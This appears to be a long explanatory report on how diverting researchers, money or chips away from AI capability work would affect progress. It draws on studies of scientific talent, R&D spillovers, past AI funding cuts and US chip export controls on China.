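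Americans whose research overlapped most with the Soviets' became less productive and less likely to write very influential papers. Some moved to lower-ranked universities or left research altogether. The émigrés' papers roughly made up for those the Americans no longer wrote, so total output barely grew.

Borjas and Doran attribute this partly to a shortage of jobs. Between 1990–91 and 1994–95, the number of full-time posts for mathematicians with doctorates at PhD-granting universities rose from only 6,008 to 6,147. At the highest-ranked universities it fell from 3,740 to 3,613, so a newcomer who got a job at a PhD-granting university often kept someone else out.

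The same mechanism could apply when a researcher leaves. If the lab fills the job, research falls only by the difference between what the leaver and the replacement would produce. Mathematicians at weaker universities could probably have done much of the work if they had been given better jobs.

But the total output figures are weak evidence for this. The émigrés added only 1.5% to the number of active mathematicians in the US, or about 3.4% when Borjas and Doran weighted them by past papers. Even if they had displaced nobody, total output would have risen by only a few per cent, which would have been hard to detect. The losses among Americans with overlapping research are stronger evidence.

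AI labs also differ from mathematics departments in that they can create jobs quickly when they have money. But a lab's compute is limited, and its researchers compete for it. When a researcher leaves, the lab can give that person's share to a colleague whose experiment would otherwise have waited. Even before it hires anyone, the lab loses only the difference in value between the two experiments.

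### Losing the people who direct large experiments

The replacement may be much worse when the person who leaves is one of the few who can direct a large experiment. Borjas and Doran summarise three studies on the loss of outstanding scientists. Azoulay, Zivin and Wang found that scientists became much less productive after a star co-author died. Waldinger studied scientists who left Germany during the Nazi era, and found that their doctoral students suffered. In later work, he found no loss of productivity among the colleagues they left behind.

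These results suggest that losing a star does the most damage to the people who work directly with them. Large AI experiments involve many close collaborators, so the loss could slow a lab's work more than that of a university department in which professors work separately. But a star who moves to a drug company can still answer questions and write papers with former colleagues, so the loss may be smaller than after a star's death.

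A short formula separates the importance of the leavers from the quality of their replacements:

fall in research labour = q × (1 − r)

The leavers' share of the lab's research labour is q, and their replacements' productivity relative to theirs is r. If 40 average researchers leave the 4,000-person lab (q = 1%) and their replacements are 90% as productive (r = 0.9), research labour falls by 0.1% and the delay is one to two hours.

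If the 40 people who direct the largest experiments leave instead, they might take 20% of the research labour with them. Replacements half as productive would reduce the loss to 10%, and the delay would again be five to nine days. If extra compute couldn't make up for any of the lost labour, the delay would be about two weeks.

The values of q and r are guesses. Economists have struggled to measure how productivity varies between researchers, because scientific output is hard to count and funders rarely allocate money by price. Goolsbee's data and the mathematics studies cover large groups, so they are more informative about average staff. The studies of stars are closer to the case of the 40 directors, but they don't cover anyone who decides how a company uses thousands of chips. The formula also leaves out the risk that an inexperienced replacement makes a bad decision and wastes weeks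 of a lab's compute.

AI agents can't easily fill these jobs yet either, judging by METR's review of Anthropic.

A departure also counts as diversion only if the researcher leaves AI capability research altogether. If a senior researcher leaves OpenAI for Anthropic, OpenAI may slow down, but Anthropic gains most of what OpenAI loses. The frontier might even advance faster if the researcher has better colleagues or more compute in the new job.

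### From universities to AI companies

Over the past decade, talent has moved into AI companies. Wells describes 2025 research by Jurowetzki and colleagues, which found that young AI researchers at top universities were moving to corporate labs, where they produced less novel and less influential exploratory science.

The companies may have caused this by giving researchers more practical work. But companies tend to hire people after a notable success, and most people's next project would be less remarkable wherever they worked. Companies can also keep their best methods secret, so published papers may understate what their researchers achieve.

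A researcher who stops doing exploratory research may help build a much better model, so less novel science doesn't necessarily slow AI progress. Moving that person back to a university would probably slow the company at first. But if they made and published an important discovery there, every lab could use it, and AI might advance faster in the long run. Moving researchers from AI companies to universities is therefore less likely to slow AI than moving them to an unrelated industry.

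Borjas and Doran found that students of the Soviet émigrés were more productive over their careers than other students at the same universities. If good AI researchers have the same effect on their students, moving one from a company to a university would reduce the company's research now but could give AI more skilled people later.

### The proposal to recruit researchers away

On online forums, some people worried about AI have proposed trying to persuade capability researchers to leave, mostly for AI safety research. They would talk to researchers individually, offer fellowships and train newcomers to recruit others. They also want to make capability research less prestigious, like jobs at oil companies, which can pay well but carry little prestige.

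Critics think the field of AI research is too large to slow by moving talent out of it. More than 10,000 people attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2019, and the field has hundreds of thousands of people if you include engineers. Some prominent researchers have spent dozens of hours on the arguments about AI risk without changing their minds.

Supporters reply that a few companies and universities make most of the progress, so perhaps fewer than 1,000 people matter. Spending 50 hours with each of 1,000 people would take 25 recruiters about a year. That is feasible, but the researchers may still not give up well-paid and interesting jobs.

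AI companies can also outbid most other employers. Staff costs are at most 30% of Anthropic's spending, so doubling the pay of people who account for a tenth of those costs would raise total spending by no more than 3%. A campaign to make the work less prestigious could avoid a bidding war, because fewer people would want the jobs at any given salary. If few others had the necessary skills, higher pay would replace little of the lost talent.

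Another objection is that AI companies have many applicants to replace anyone who leaves. Supporters answer that skilled researchers aren't interchangeable, so losing one would still slow the work. The objection is stronger for ordinary staff, whose replacements are probably almost as good. It is weaker for the few people who direct large experiments, but they may also be the hardest to recruit away from AI. In the Soviet study, the most productive and experienced mathematicians were less likely to change field. Some may have stayed because they learned from the émigrés, so AI's leading researchers might be easier to move than the study suggests.

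One supporter of recruiting top researchers away from AI expected this to slow AI only "on the order of years". Even that looks optimistic, because in the growth models, losing 90% of a lab's staff delays its progress by three to seven months. Recruiting far fewer people would cause a delay of years only if they were much more important than the average researcher and almost impossible to replace.

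Recruiting capabilities researchers into safety could help safety research much more than it slows AI. One critic suggested that each doubling of research effort produces about the same amount of progress. If 10,000 people work on capabilities and 100 on safety, moving one person would reduce capabilities effort by 0.01% but increase safety effort by 1%.

Safety research may not have room for many recruits because it has too few people to mentor them. Some of its work also improves AI capabilities. For example, learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, which can make it both safer and more useful. People who leave AI research for a company that builds products on existing models can also help AI indirectly by finding new uses for it.

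The researchers who worry most about safety are probably the most likely to leave, which would make the remaining staff less cautious on average. Anthropic's safety delay lasted at least six weeks, far longer than the five to nine days in the examples above. A worried researcher with influence over decisions about such delays might slow AI more by staying than by leaving.

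## How spending in other industries comes back to AI

A machine-learning researcher who moves to a drug company will probably keep using AI there, so AI developers may get back some of what they lost. These gains can come through customers' payments, hardware, knowledge, or the profits and staff of successful companies. The return share in the accounting rule includes all four.

### Customers' payments

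An AI developer trains a model once and sells it to many customers. It can spend whatever they pay above the cost of serving them on the next model. By the second quarter of 2026, customers' payments covered Anthropic's running costs, including research, whereas OpenAI still relied mainly on investors in 2025.

Customers can fund AI without buying it. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and until recently they paid for their data centres out of their own earnings. A housebuilder that advertises new flats on Google therefore contributes a little to Google's AI research.

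AI keeps getting cheaper for a given level of ability, but customers won't necessarily spend more on it as a result. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, divide the economy into companies that produce AI and companies that use it. At the companies that use it, spending on AI relative to wages follows this rule:

change in ln(AI spending / wage bill) = (σ − 1) × change in ln(wage / cost of AI)

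Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between AI and workers. If the cost of AI falls by half relative to wages, AI spending relative to the wage bill rises by 41% when σ is 1.5 and falls by 29% when σ is 0.5. It falls in the second case because companies save money on the AI they already use and find few new uses for it.

Bontadini and colleagues argue that spending on AI lags behind the fall in its cost because a company has to redesign its work and retrain its staff before AI is much use. A drug company that receives diverted money this year may therefore buy little from AI developers until it has reorganised its research.

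### Chips, power and buildings

Nvidia originally designed its graphics chips for video games, and gamers' spending paid for the chips' development. Drawing a scene means doing many simple calculations at once, and so does training a neural network. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto trained an image-recognition network, AlexNet, on two Nvidia gaming cards. AlexNet won a major competition by a wide margin, and its success drew many other researchers to neural networks.

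The same spending on games would help AI less today. Nvidia now earns most of its revenue from data centres, so it doesn't need gamers to fund new designs. Gaming cards and AI hardware both need memory chips, which are scarce, so more spending on games in 2026 could make AI hardware slightly more expensive.

Meta's case is more recent. Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that Meta had fallen behind TikTok because it had too few chips to train the system that recommends short videos. Meta ordered enough chips to catch up, then doubled the order in case something else came along that needed them. As a result, it had chips available when it wanted to train large language models. Only half of the order was for video, though, and a company without Meta's profits might not have bought the other half.

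Bitcoin mining sites can be converted to AI use even though their chips can't. The chips do only one kind of calculation, but miners also own buildings with large connections to the electricity grid. In 2024 the mining company Core Scientific agreed to host AI chips for CoreWeave under 12-year contracts. CoreWeave itself started out mining another cryptocurrency, Ethereum, on graphics chips that could also run AI.

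Some transformers take up to three years to arrive, so an existing grid connection may be worth more to an AI company than the money that originally paid for it. Money diverted to Bitcoin mining takes electricity away from AI at first, but it also pays for grid connections that AI companies can use if mining becomes less profitable than hosting AI computers. This makes Bitcoin different from, for example, a housing estate, which also has a grid connection but won't be converted into a data centre.

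### Knowledge

Work on one application can produce a method that is useful in many others. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and tested it mainly on translation from English into German and French. They published the design, so other developers could use it.

But an AI company paid for that research and had many other uses for the result. A drug company that finds a better way to train models on molecules may keep it secret, or the method may work only on molecules.

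Knowledge from other industries can also return to AI research through free software. One answer on online forums was that funding open-source machine-learning tools mostly shortens the time between a research paper and the use of its method in ordinary products, without directly making stronger AI arrive sooner. But some tools also help with training. For example, many websites mislabel their text encoding, and a program that corrects this lets developers recover a little more training data. Useful products may also attract investors by making the benefits of AI research easier to see.

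### Profits and people

High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, used machine learning systems to trade shares. It hired people who could build them and bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. In 2023 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, set up DeepSeek with funding from High-Flyer. DeepSeek soon came close to the frontier of AI despite limits on the chips it could buy.

In 2023, the profits, chips and experience of the fund High-Flyer helped create a new AI lab, DeepSeek. Five years earlier, an observer could reasonably have counted the AI researchers joining the fund as lost to finance. But DeepSeek is well known because it succeeded. Many other funds have hired machine-learning experts without founding a lab, so finance probably returns much less to AI on average than this case suggests.

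High-Flyer also shows why the founder's interests matter. A company's owners can spend its profits on anything, so the owner of a housebuilder could fund an AI lab too. But someone who made a fortune from machine learning is more likely to want to, and already employs people with the skills the lab would need.

### Why applications and better AI encourage each other

Economists call a technology general-purpose if many industries use it and if improvements to it encourage new uses, which in turn encourage further improvements. Semiconductors are a standard example. In the 1990s, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg modelled such a technology as a game between the industry that improves it and the industries that build applications with it.

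Better machine learning makes more applications worth building. A hospital would refuse a system that misreads one scan in ten but might buy one that misreads one in a thousand. Once hospitals, banks and law firms have built products around a model, improving it benefits all of them, so the developer can charge more for the improvement and has more reason to spend money on it.

In this account, the AI developer and its customers both invest too little. The developer ignores the benefit that its customers keep, and each customer ignores how its product encourages the developer to improve the model. Customers also benefit one another, because a bank's payments help fund a model that a drug company uses.

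Moving money from developers to application companies therefore reduces AI research directly but gives the developers more reason to do it. A simple version of the loop combines the two effects:

change in AI research = (m × v − u) / (1 − m × n)

The diversion removes u% of AI research and increases spending on applications by v%. When application spending rises by 1%, AI research rises by m%. When AI research rises by 1%, application spending rises by n%.

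Suppose application spending is a fifth of AI research spending. Moving 1% of the research money (u) to applications then increases application spending by 5% (v). If n is 0.5 and m is 0.1, AI research falls by about 0.5%. If m is 0.3 instead, it rises by about 0.6%. The loop makes the change larger in both cases, but AI research rises only if m × v is larger than u.

No study found so far estimates m for frontier AI. m probably depends on how long application companies have had to respond. Bontadini and colleagues place the faster feedback loop in the companies that produce AI, where AI systems help build new ones and so reduce their cost. The companies that use AI have a weaker, slower loop, in which reorganising makes AI more useful and more useful AI makes further reorganising worthwhile. If that is right, diversion moves money from the faster loop to the slower one. In the first few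 years m would then be small and diversion would set AI back, even if applications encouraged much more AI research later.

### A model of knowledge moving between industries

Liu and Ma (2021), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, asked how a country should divide its researchers between fields when discoveries in one field help with discoveries in others. Their model also shows how moving research out of computing would affect later progress in computing. It starts with an equation for the flow of new ideas in field i:

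new ideas in field i = η_i × s_i × (q_1^ω_i1 × q_2^ω_i2 × …)

The number of scientists in field i is s_i, and η_i covers anything else that makes research there easy or hard. Each q is a field's accumulated knowledge. The weight ω_ij measures how much field i relies on field j, and each field's weights add up to 1. Liu and Ma estimate these weights from patent citations. If 5% of the citations in computing patents are to medical patents, computing's weight on medicine is 0.05.

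Knowledge in a field then grows according to how many new ideas it produces compared with what it already knows:

growth of q_i = λ × ln(new ideas in field i / q_i)

The more knowledge a field already has, the more new ideas it needs to keep growing at the same rate. The parameter λ sets how fast research turns into usable knowledge. Liu and Ma chose 0.17 for λ because the effect of past patents on new ones halves in about four years.

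If each field keeps a constant share of all research, every field eventually grows at the same rate, because each relies on the others directly or indirectly. That rate is:

long-run growth = constant + λ × (a_1 × ln b_1 + a_2 × ln b_2 + …)

Field i has a share b_i of all research and a centrality a_i, which is high when other central fields rely on field i. The centralities add up to 1. The long-run effect of moving research is the formula's result for the new shares minus its result for the old ones, so the constant cancels. A small move raises growth if a_i/b_i is higher in the field that gains researchers than in the field that loses them. Researchers therefore add the most to growth when they move to a central field that has few of them, and growth falls little when they leave a crowded field.

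The long run can be very long. Suppose computing and one other field have the same number of researchers, and a tenth of computing's researchers move to the other field. Suppose also, for illustration, that computing's weight on the other field is 0.05 and the other field's weight on computing is 0.15. Computing's centrality is then 0.75.

In the model, the growth of computing knowledge at first falls by 1.8 percentage points a year. The other field begins to produce more knowledge, some of which helps computing. After five years, this has made up only about 7% of the loss in growth. It eventually makes up almost half, but reaching half of that eventual recovery takes about 20 years. The model therefore implies almost no recovery over the few years that most AI forecasts focus on.

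In real patent data covering 131 fields, computing is the second most central field, after medical science and just ahead of the field that includes semiconductors. Central fields rarely cite less central ones, which cite them heavily, so computing research would gain little from a typical peripheral field. Medicine's high rank suggests that drug discovery might contribute more, but it doesn't show that computing relies on medicine directly. A field can be central because it relies mostly on its own research and many other fields cite it.

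Liu and Ma also found that the US did too little research on semiconductors. If that is still true, moving money from AI into chip research could eventually speed up AI, because AI needs better chips. Their data predate the AI boom, though, so the shortage of research may have shrunk.

Liu and Ma tested whether citations trace real flows of knowledge by comparing patents in 95 US industries over time. An industry produced more patents after the industries it cites had produced more, while patents in the industries that cite it had no detectable effect on its patenting. The result held when Liu and Ma used differences in state tax credits for research to isolate changes that didn't come from shared demand or shared opportunities.

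This counts against the claim that users of machine learning return much knowledge to it, because an industry that only uses AI methods is in the group with no detectable effect on the fields it draws from. But the margin of error allows for an effect up to about a third as large as the one in the other direction. An industry can also both use AI methods and contribute new ones, as Google did in its translation work.

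A drug company could spend a lot on AI models without producing any knowledge that AI developers can use. In the US, how much industries cite one another has a correlation of only 0.32 with how much they buy from one another. The money and the knowledge that come back to AI therefore need separate estimates.

The model is more reliable for the direction of the effect than for its size. In the 2021 version, Liu and Ma estimated that dividing US research as efficiently as Japan does would raise welfare by more than 19.6%. In the 2024 draft, they estimated that even the ideal division would raise it by only 8%. Their patent data end in 2014, and the computing category covers much more than machine learning. Frontier labs also keep many of their methods secret, so those methods don't appear in patents.

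### Spillovers between companies

Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen measured spillovers between companies instead of whole industries. A company's research helps other companies by producing knowledge they can use, but it also hurts them by letting the company take their customers. To tell these effects apart, the researchers measured how similar two companies' technologies were and, separately, how much their markets overlapped.

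Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the study with more companies and 15 more years of data. They measure the technological closeness of two companies from the share of each one's patents in 426 categories:

closeness = sum of (T_i × T_j) / √(sum of T_i² × sum of T_j²)

T_i and T_j are the shares of each company's patents that fall in a given category. Closeness is 1 if the companies patent in the same proportions and 0 if they have no category in common. Each company's pool of outside knowledge is the accumulated research spending of all other companies, weighted by their closeness to it.

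An AI lab might have 90% of its patents in computing and 10% in chips. A drug company with 20% of its patents in computing and 80% in chemistry would have a closeness of 0.24 to the lab. A gaming chip designer with patents split evenly between computing and chips would have a closeness of 0.78, and a housebuilder with patents only on building methods would have zero. If a rival lab with the same patent mix as the first moved $1 of research to the drug company, the first lab's pool would shrink by 76 cents. If the dollar went to the gaming chip designer instead, the pool would shrink by only 22 cents.

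Lucking and colleagues studied 1,985 listed US companies, using changes in research tax credits to help separate cause from coincidence. They found that companies gained substantially from the research of technologically similar companies and lost a smaller amount from the research of competitors. Extra research spending returned about 14% to the company that paid for it and 58% to society. These spillovers were about as large in the 2010s as in the mid-1980s, with a temporary increase during the technology boom of 1995–2004.

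The gap of 44 percentage points adds up the benefits to every other company, and a frontier lab would get only a small part of them, so the gap can't be read as the share of spending that comes back to AI. The research also doesn't measure separately how much AI companies gain from drug companies and how much drug companies gain from AI companies. It does support the idea that knowledge comes back mostly from companies with similar technology, which suggests that AI would gain more from applied machine learning than from housing.

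### Police data and facial recognition

Some Chinese police spending goes to AI companies. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) studied facial recognition companies that had won contracts with public security agencies. These companies often get access to surveillance video, which they can use to train their systems. They may then sell the improved systems to other customers, such as shops.

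A contract could also reduce a company's commercial work, because engineers who build software for the police can't build it for shops at the same time. The net effect depends on whether the reusable data and know-how are worth more than the engineers' lost time.

Beraja and colleagues compared companies before and after their first police contract. They called a contract data-rich if the area had more surveillance cameras per person than the median (387 companies) and data-scarce if it had fewer (532 companies). Comparing the two groups helped control for the benefits that any government contract brings, such as money and a better reputation.

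Over three years, the companies with data-rich contracts released about 1.9 more commercial products than those with data-scarce ones, an increase of 20.2% over their earlier output. They also released 2.9 more products for government. The two groups had followed similar trends before their contracts, and the result was much the same when Beraja and colleagues counted only major releases. The companies seem to have gained more from access to the data than they lost in engineers' time.

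This is the best evidence here that another sector's spending can help AI companies develop products. But it measures the value of the data, not the money, since customers paid both groups of companies. It also counts products, and a company can release many of them without advancing the frontier of AI. Facial recognition needs pictures of faces, and police forces have huge numbers of them. A drug company has valuable data on molecules, but it may not let an AI developer reuse that data, which might do little for a general language model anyway.

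### Growth in companies that use AI

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, studied the opposite flow, from AI to the companies that use it. They measured a company's investment in AI by the share of its staff with AI skills, which they identified from job histories and job advertisements. That share grew more than sevenfold between 2010 and 2018.

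Companies that invested more in AI grew faster. An increase of one standard deviation in AI investment over eight years was associated with 19.5% more sales, 18.1% more employees and a 22.3% higher market value. The growth came two to three years after the investment, mostly from new products. Sales per worker and overall productivity didn't change.

Fast-growing companies might have had more money to hire AI specialists. To test this, Babina and colleagues compared companies by whether they had long hired from universities that happened to be strong in AI research, which made it easier to find specialists later. AI investment predicted growth in this comparison too.

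This evidence supports the first half of the general-purpose technology story, in which better AI makes applications worthwhile. It doesn't support the second half, because it doesn't measure how much the companies paid AI developers or whether the developers improved their models as a result. Customers who benefit from AI will probably want more of it, but that is an inference.

These companies also competed with AI labs for specialists, whose scarcity Babina and colleagues describe as one of the main limits on companies' use of AI. From 2010 to 2018, companies outside AI may have taken talent from the labs well before they paid the labs much.

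The table shows which of these studies can say something about money and knowledge coming back to AI.

| Study | What it measures | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and Ma | Patents and citations across fields | Into and out of computing, but not AI specifically |
| Lucking and colleagues | Effects of companies' research on one another | Both directions combined |
| Beraja and colleagues | Commercial software after police contracts | Into AI companies |
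| Babina and colleagues | Growth of companies that hire AI specialists | Out of AI only |

### Ten billion dollars and three destinations

None of these studies estimates how much of each dollar that leaves AI comes back, so an example has to assume a share. Suppose investors move $10 billion out of AI capability research and other investors replace 60% of it. The research then loses $4 billion, before counting any money that comes back through other industries.

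For cash, the return share is the fraction of new spending that goes to AI developers, multiplied by the fraction they keep. At Anthropic's rate for the first half of 2026, they keep 66 cents of each dollar. If a company that builds applications spends 30% of its money on access to AI models, about 20% of its spending returns. If a drug company spends 7.5%, about 5% returns. Housing returns nothing in this example, but the true figure would be slightly higher because housebuilders buy advertisements.

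| Destination | Assumed return share | Replaced | Returned | Net loss to AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Housing | 0% | $6.0 billion | $0 | $4.0 billion |
| Drug discovery | 5% | $6.0 billion | $0.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Applied machine learning | 20% | $6.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion |

The replacement and return shares are assumptions. In this example, AI loses twice as much when the money goes to housing as when it goes to applied machine learning. If the whole loss came out of Anthropic's compute spending, at its third-quarter rate of about $40 billion a year, it would delay Anthropic's progress by about three weeks for housing and a week and a half for applied machine learning.

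For AI to break even, the return share would have to be 40%. At 66 cents on the dollar, an application company would have to spend about 61% of its money on AI models, which leaves little for its own staff and office. If other investors replaced 90% of the money AI lost instead of 60%, the return share would only have to be 10%, and the company would have to spend about 15% on models. Whether applied machine learning slows AI therefore depends at least as much on other investors as on the application companies.

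The example counts only payments to developers. Including the value of hardware, knowledge and trained people could raise the return share for applied machine learning to 50%, the share in the first example of the accounting rule, where AI gained $1 billion. But those benefits would have to be worth $3 billion to AI developers to turn the $2 billion loss into a $1 billion gain. Patent evidence suggests that knowledge, at least, returns too slowly to be worth that much within a few years.

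Money that comes back later is also worth less to an AI company. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year. If that continued, $1 billion returned after two years would be a sixteenth as large a share of its compute budget as $1 billion withdrawn today. It could help pay for a later model, but it would do little to undo the delay to the current one.

### Does customers' money reach frontier research?

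A company that builds a legal assistant can download a free model and run it on rented chips. The chipmaker and the data centre get paid, but the developer that trained the model gets nothing. For companies like this, the objection that application revenue doesn't reach frontier research is correct, and the only money that comes back to AI is what hardware suppliers spend on better chips or more capacity.

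The share of a company's payment to a frontier lab that can fund research has changed over time. In early 2025, Anthropic kept very little of its revenue after direct costs, so little was left for research. By the first half of 2026, it kept about two-thirds, and most of its compute spending went to training, research and internal use, so application revenue was clearly reaching frontier research. Even a lab that loses money overall, as OpenAI did in 2025, can put part of an extra customer's payment toward research if serving that customer costs less than the payment.

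It is harder to know whether the money adds to research or replaces money that investors would have supplied. An extra $1 billion from customers might just lead Anthropic to sell fewer shares, or it might reassure investors and lenders enough that they provide more money. The same uncertainty affects the argument over AI divestment.

OpenAI and Anthropic both raised large sums while their revenue was growing quickly, which fits the second possibility better. But investors may have been responding to the models' abilities, which also attracted the customers. A better test would find a change in customers' spending that was unrelated to the models' quality, and check whether the developers' research budgets rose or fell with it.

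## Past funding losses and forecasts of another

AI research has lost much of its funding before, in periods now called AI winters. These periods don't show clearly how much losing funding slows progress, because funders usually left after disappointing results, when progress might have slowed anyway. The most useful cases are ones where money or chips became scarce for some other reason.

### The Lighthill report

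In the early 1970s, Donald Michie's lab at the University of Edinburgh was Britain's most important centre for AI research. The Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review the field. John McCarthy explained in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the council wanted help deciding which AI projects to support.

In his 1973 report, Lighthill said that computers had brought real gains in factory automation and had helped psychology and neurology, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), but he was dismissive of AI research for its own sake. He wrote that no part of the field had yet produced "the major impact that was then promised" (quoted in *NLP Meets the World*, 2025).

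Disappointing research was only one of several reasons for the cuts. The council may have wanted the answer Lighthill gave. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council steered him towards a conclusion before he reached his own. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, he argues that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify ending its support for Michie's lab. Researchers at Edinburgh also got on badly with one another. Alan Bundy, then a research assistant there, recalled in an interview with Archives of IT that general meetings had been "riotous".

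Williams (2024) calls the following years a lean time for British AI. Edinburgh set up a separate unit for Michie in 1974, and by 1979 its Department of Artificial Intelligence had only four academic staff. The department grew rapidly after 1983, when the government launched the Alvey programme in response to Japan's plans for more advanced computers. Michie co-founded a new AI institute in Glasgow the same year.

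In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill claimed that his report had "greatly helped" AI at Edinburgh by leading the university to reorganise it, though he had an obvious interest in thinking so. A month before the letter, the computer scientist Roger Needham, who had broadly agreed with the report in 1973, co-wrote a review that recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. This suggests that even someone who had sympathised with the cuts thought they had gone too far.

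The cuts probably set back the growth of Britain's leading AI centre by about ten years. They set back AI worldwide much less, because most AI research was American and researchers could move. Geoffrey Hinton, who later led the revival of neural networks, trained in AI at Edinburgh in the 1970s and then built his career in North America.

*A brief history of AI* (2021) repeats the usual account, in which the Lighthill report and an earlier American report on machine translation led the British and American governments to cut AI funding. Haigh doubts that the Lighthill report had much influence in the US. In 1973 Congress barred ARPA, the defence research agency that had paid for most American AI research, from funding work without a direct military use. Congress was worried about the military's power over universities, so the restriction had little to do with how well AI research was going.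 It is therefore a better test than the British cuts of how losing funding affects progress.

AI continued to attract people after the restriction. The main American society for AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, while its parent organisation had almost stopped growing. Some researchers who lost military funding found other sponsors. Peter Hart worked on a robot at SRI, a Californian research institute, until the ARPA funding ran out. He moved into expert systems, ran an AI lab for the oil services company Schlumberger, and then started his own company.

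But membership figures measure interest in AI, not how quickly it improved. ARPA had given most of its AI money to a few labs, mainly at MIT and Stanford, and those labs may have achieved less after 1973 even as the field grew. Frontier research today is about as concentrated as it was then, so the ARPA-funded labs' results would be more informative than the size of the society, but nobody seems to have measured them.

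### The collapse of expert systems

Funding returned in the early 1980s, mostly for expert systems, which are programs that apply hundreds of rules taken from interviews with human specialists. The computer maker DEC used one to work out which parts each customer's order needed, and claimed that this system and a related one saved it more than $40 million a year. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts commercial investment at about $1 billion in 1985. ARPA, by then renamed DARPA, began a large programme in 1983 that included a self-driving military vehicle.

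The market collapsed within a few years. Haigh explains in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that companies bought software to replace experts and then had to hire new experts to maintain it. DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems by 1989, and a shortage of AI specialists had driven up their pay. The programs were also unreliable in cases their rules didn't cover. Some customers had bought special computers to run them, but cheaper general-purpose machines soon did the same job.

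DARPA gave up on the self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing money to high-performance machines for numerical work. General budget cuts under President Reagan contributed to this. But most funders left because the technology had disappointed them, so the loss of money alone can't explain the slump that followed.

In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh reports no evidence that established AI professors moved to other subjects in large numbers. But grants became harder to get, which left fewer openings for graduate students and recent PhDs. Attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low in about 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Some company teams continued the same work under names like "business logic".

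Other research continued because its sponsors had never thought of it as AI. IBM developed speech recognition by training statistical models on huge amounts of text. In 1984, its system could transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but processing each sentence took a mainframe all night. By the end of the 1990s, programs based on the same approach could transcribe continuous speech on a home computer. Bell Labs used data from the US Postal Service to train neural networks to read handwritten digits, and by 1996 banks could buy cheque-reading machines that used these networks. This work contributed much more to today's language models than expert systems did.

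If investors had kept funding expert systems, AI might not have advanced any faster. The Cyc project, which tried to write down common sense as rules, survived the AI winter and has grown to 30 million rules, but it never produced the general intelligence its founder wanted. More money for neural networks would probably have helped more, but they needed far more computing power and data than anyone had in 1990, and the computing power arrived largely because people bought computers for other purposes.

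A similar loss of funding would probably slow AI more today. AI companies now pay for much of the development of the chips they use, so a collapse would also reduce the supply of computing power. Most frontier researchers work for companies, which can dismiss them much more quickly than a university can dismiss a professor. Expert systems had mostly stopped improving by the time investors left, but frontier models were still improving rapidly in 2026, so a withdrawal now would take money from an approach that works.

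### Chip export controls on China

In October 2022 the US government banned sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. Chinese labs didn't lose money, but they could no longer spend it freely on the best hardware. The ban therefore offers a test of losing compute alone, for reasons unrelated to the labs' performance. It differs from diversion because a new investor can't replace the missing chips with more money.

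DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, is the best-known example of a Chinese lab economising. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed for China with slower connections between chips to comply with the first version of the ban. The model has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which is faster and takes less memory than using the usual 16-bit ones. To make up for the slow connections, its engineers arranged the work so that chips could calculate and exchange data at the same time.

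DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. That leaves out earlier experiments.

In 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, which anyone can download and are often Chinese, were about four months behind the frontier. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Under the delay rule from the growth models, a lab with 41–49% less compute than the leader would fall four months behind, and one with 61–69% less would fall seven months behind.

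But the lag isn't the same as the delay the controls caused. Chinese labs were already behind in 2022, and they might have caught up or moved ahead without the controls. The measured lag also depends on how quickly companies release their models. If an American lab tests a model internally for three months before releasing it, a Chinese lab that releases immediately will appear three months closer than it is.

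Chinese labs also had more compute than the controls would suggest. High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent, bought its 10,000 A100 chips before the ban. Chinese companies could buy the H800 legally until the US tightened the rules in October 2023. They have also rented chips in other countries, and smugglers have brought others into China.

The biggest complication is that labs behind the frontier can learn from the leaders' research, products and model outputs. If a Chinese lab had a tenth of the leader's compute and had to discover everything itself, the growth models would put it 14–17 months behind. A measured lag of four to seven months could then mean that learning from the leader had closed more than half of that gap.

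The small lag of Chinese labs is poor evidence that the frontier would barely slow if it lost funding, because Chinese labs can copy more advanced models and the leading labs can't. If investors withdrew money from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the same time, those labs would have no better model to copy to make up for the lost compute, and the Chinese labs would have less to copy.

### Whether scarcity pays for itself

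Many people took DeepSeek's success as a sign that a shortage of chips makes labs more inventive. If better methods made up for the missing chips, taking compute away from AI companies wouldn't slow them.

For that to be true, the gain would have to be very large. A lab with half as much compute needs methods twice as efficient as the ones it would otherwise have had. At the rate of improvement that Whitfill and colleagues assumed, doubling efficiency takes seven to eight months of normal research. A lab with a tenth of the compute would need about two extra years of progress. It would also have to make that progress with fewer experiments, unless it cut its training runs instead.

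Even a lab that is more efficient than others might have gone further with more chips. In the test by Whitfill and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models trained with more compute could do longer tasks, although their methods were nearly the same. Alibaba, a Chinese company working under the controls, could therefore have built a better model with more chips.

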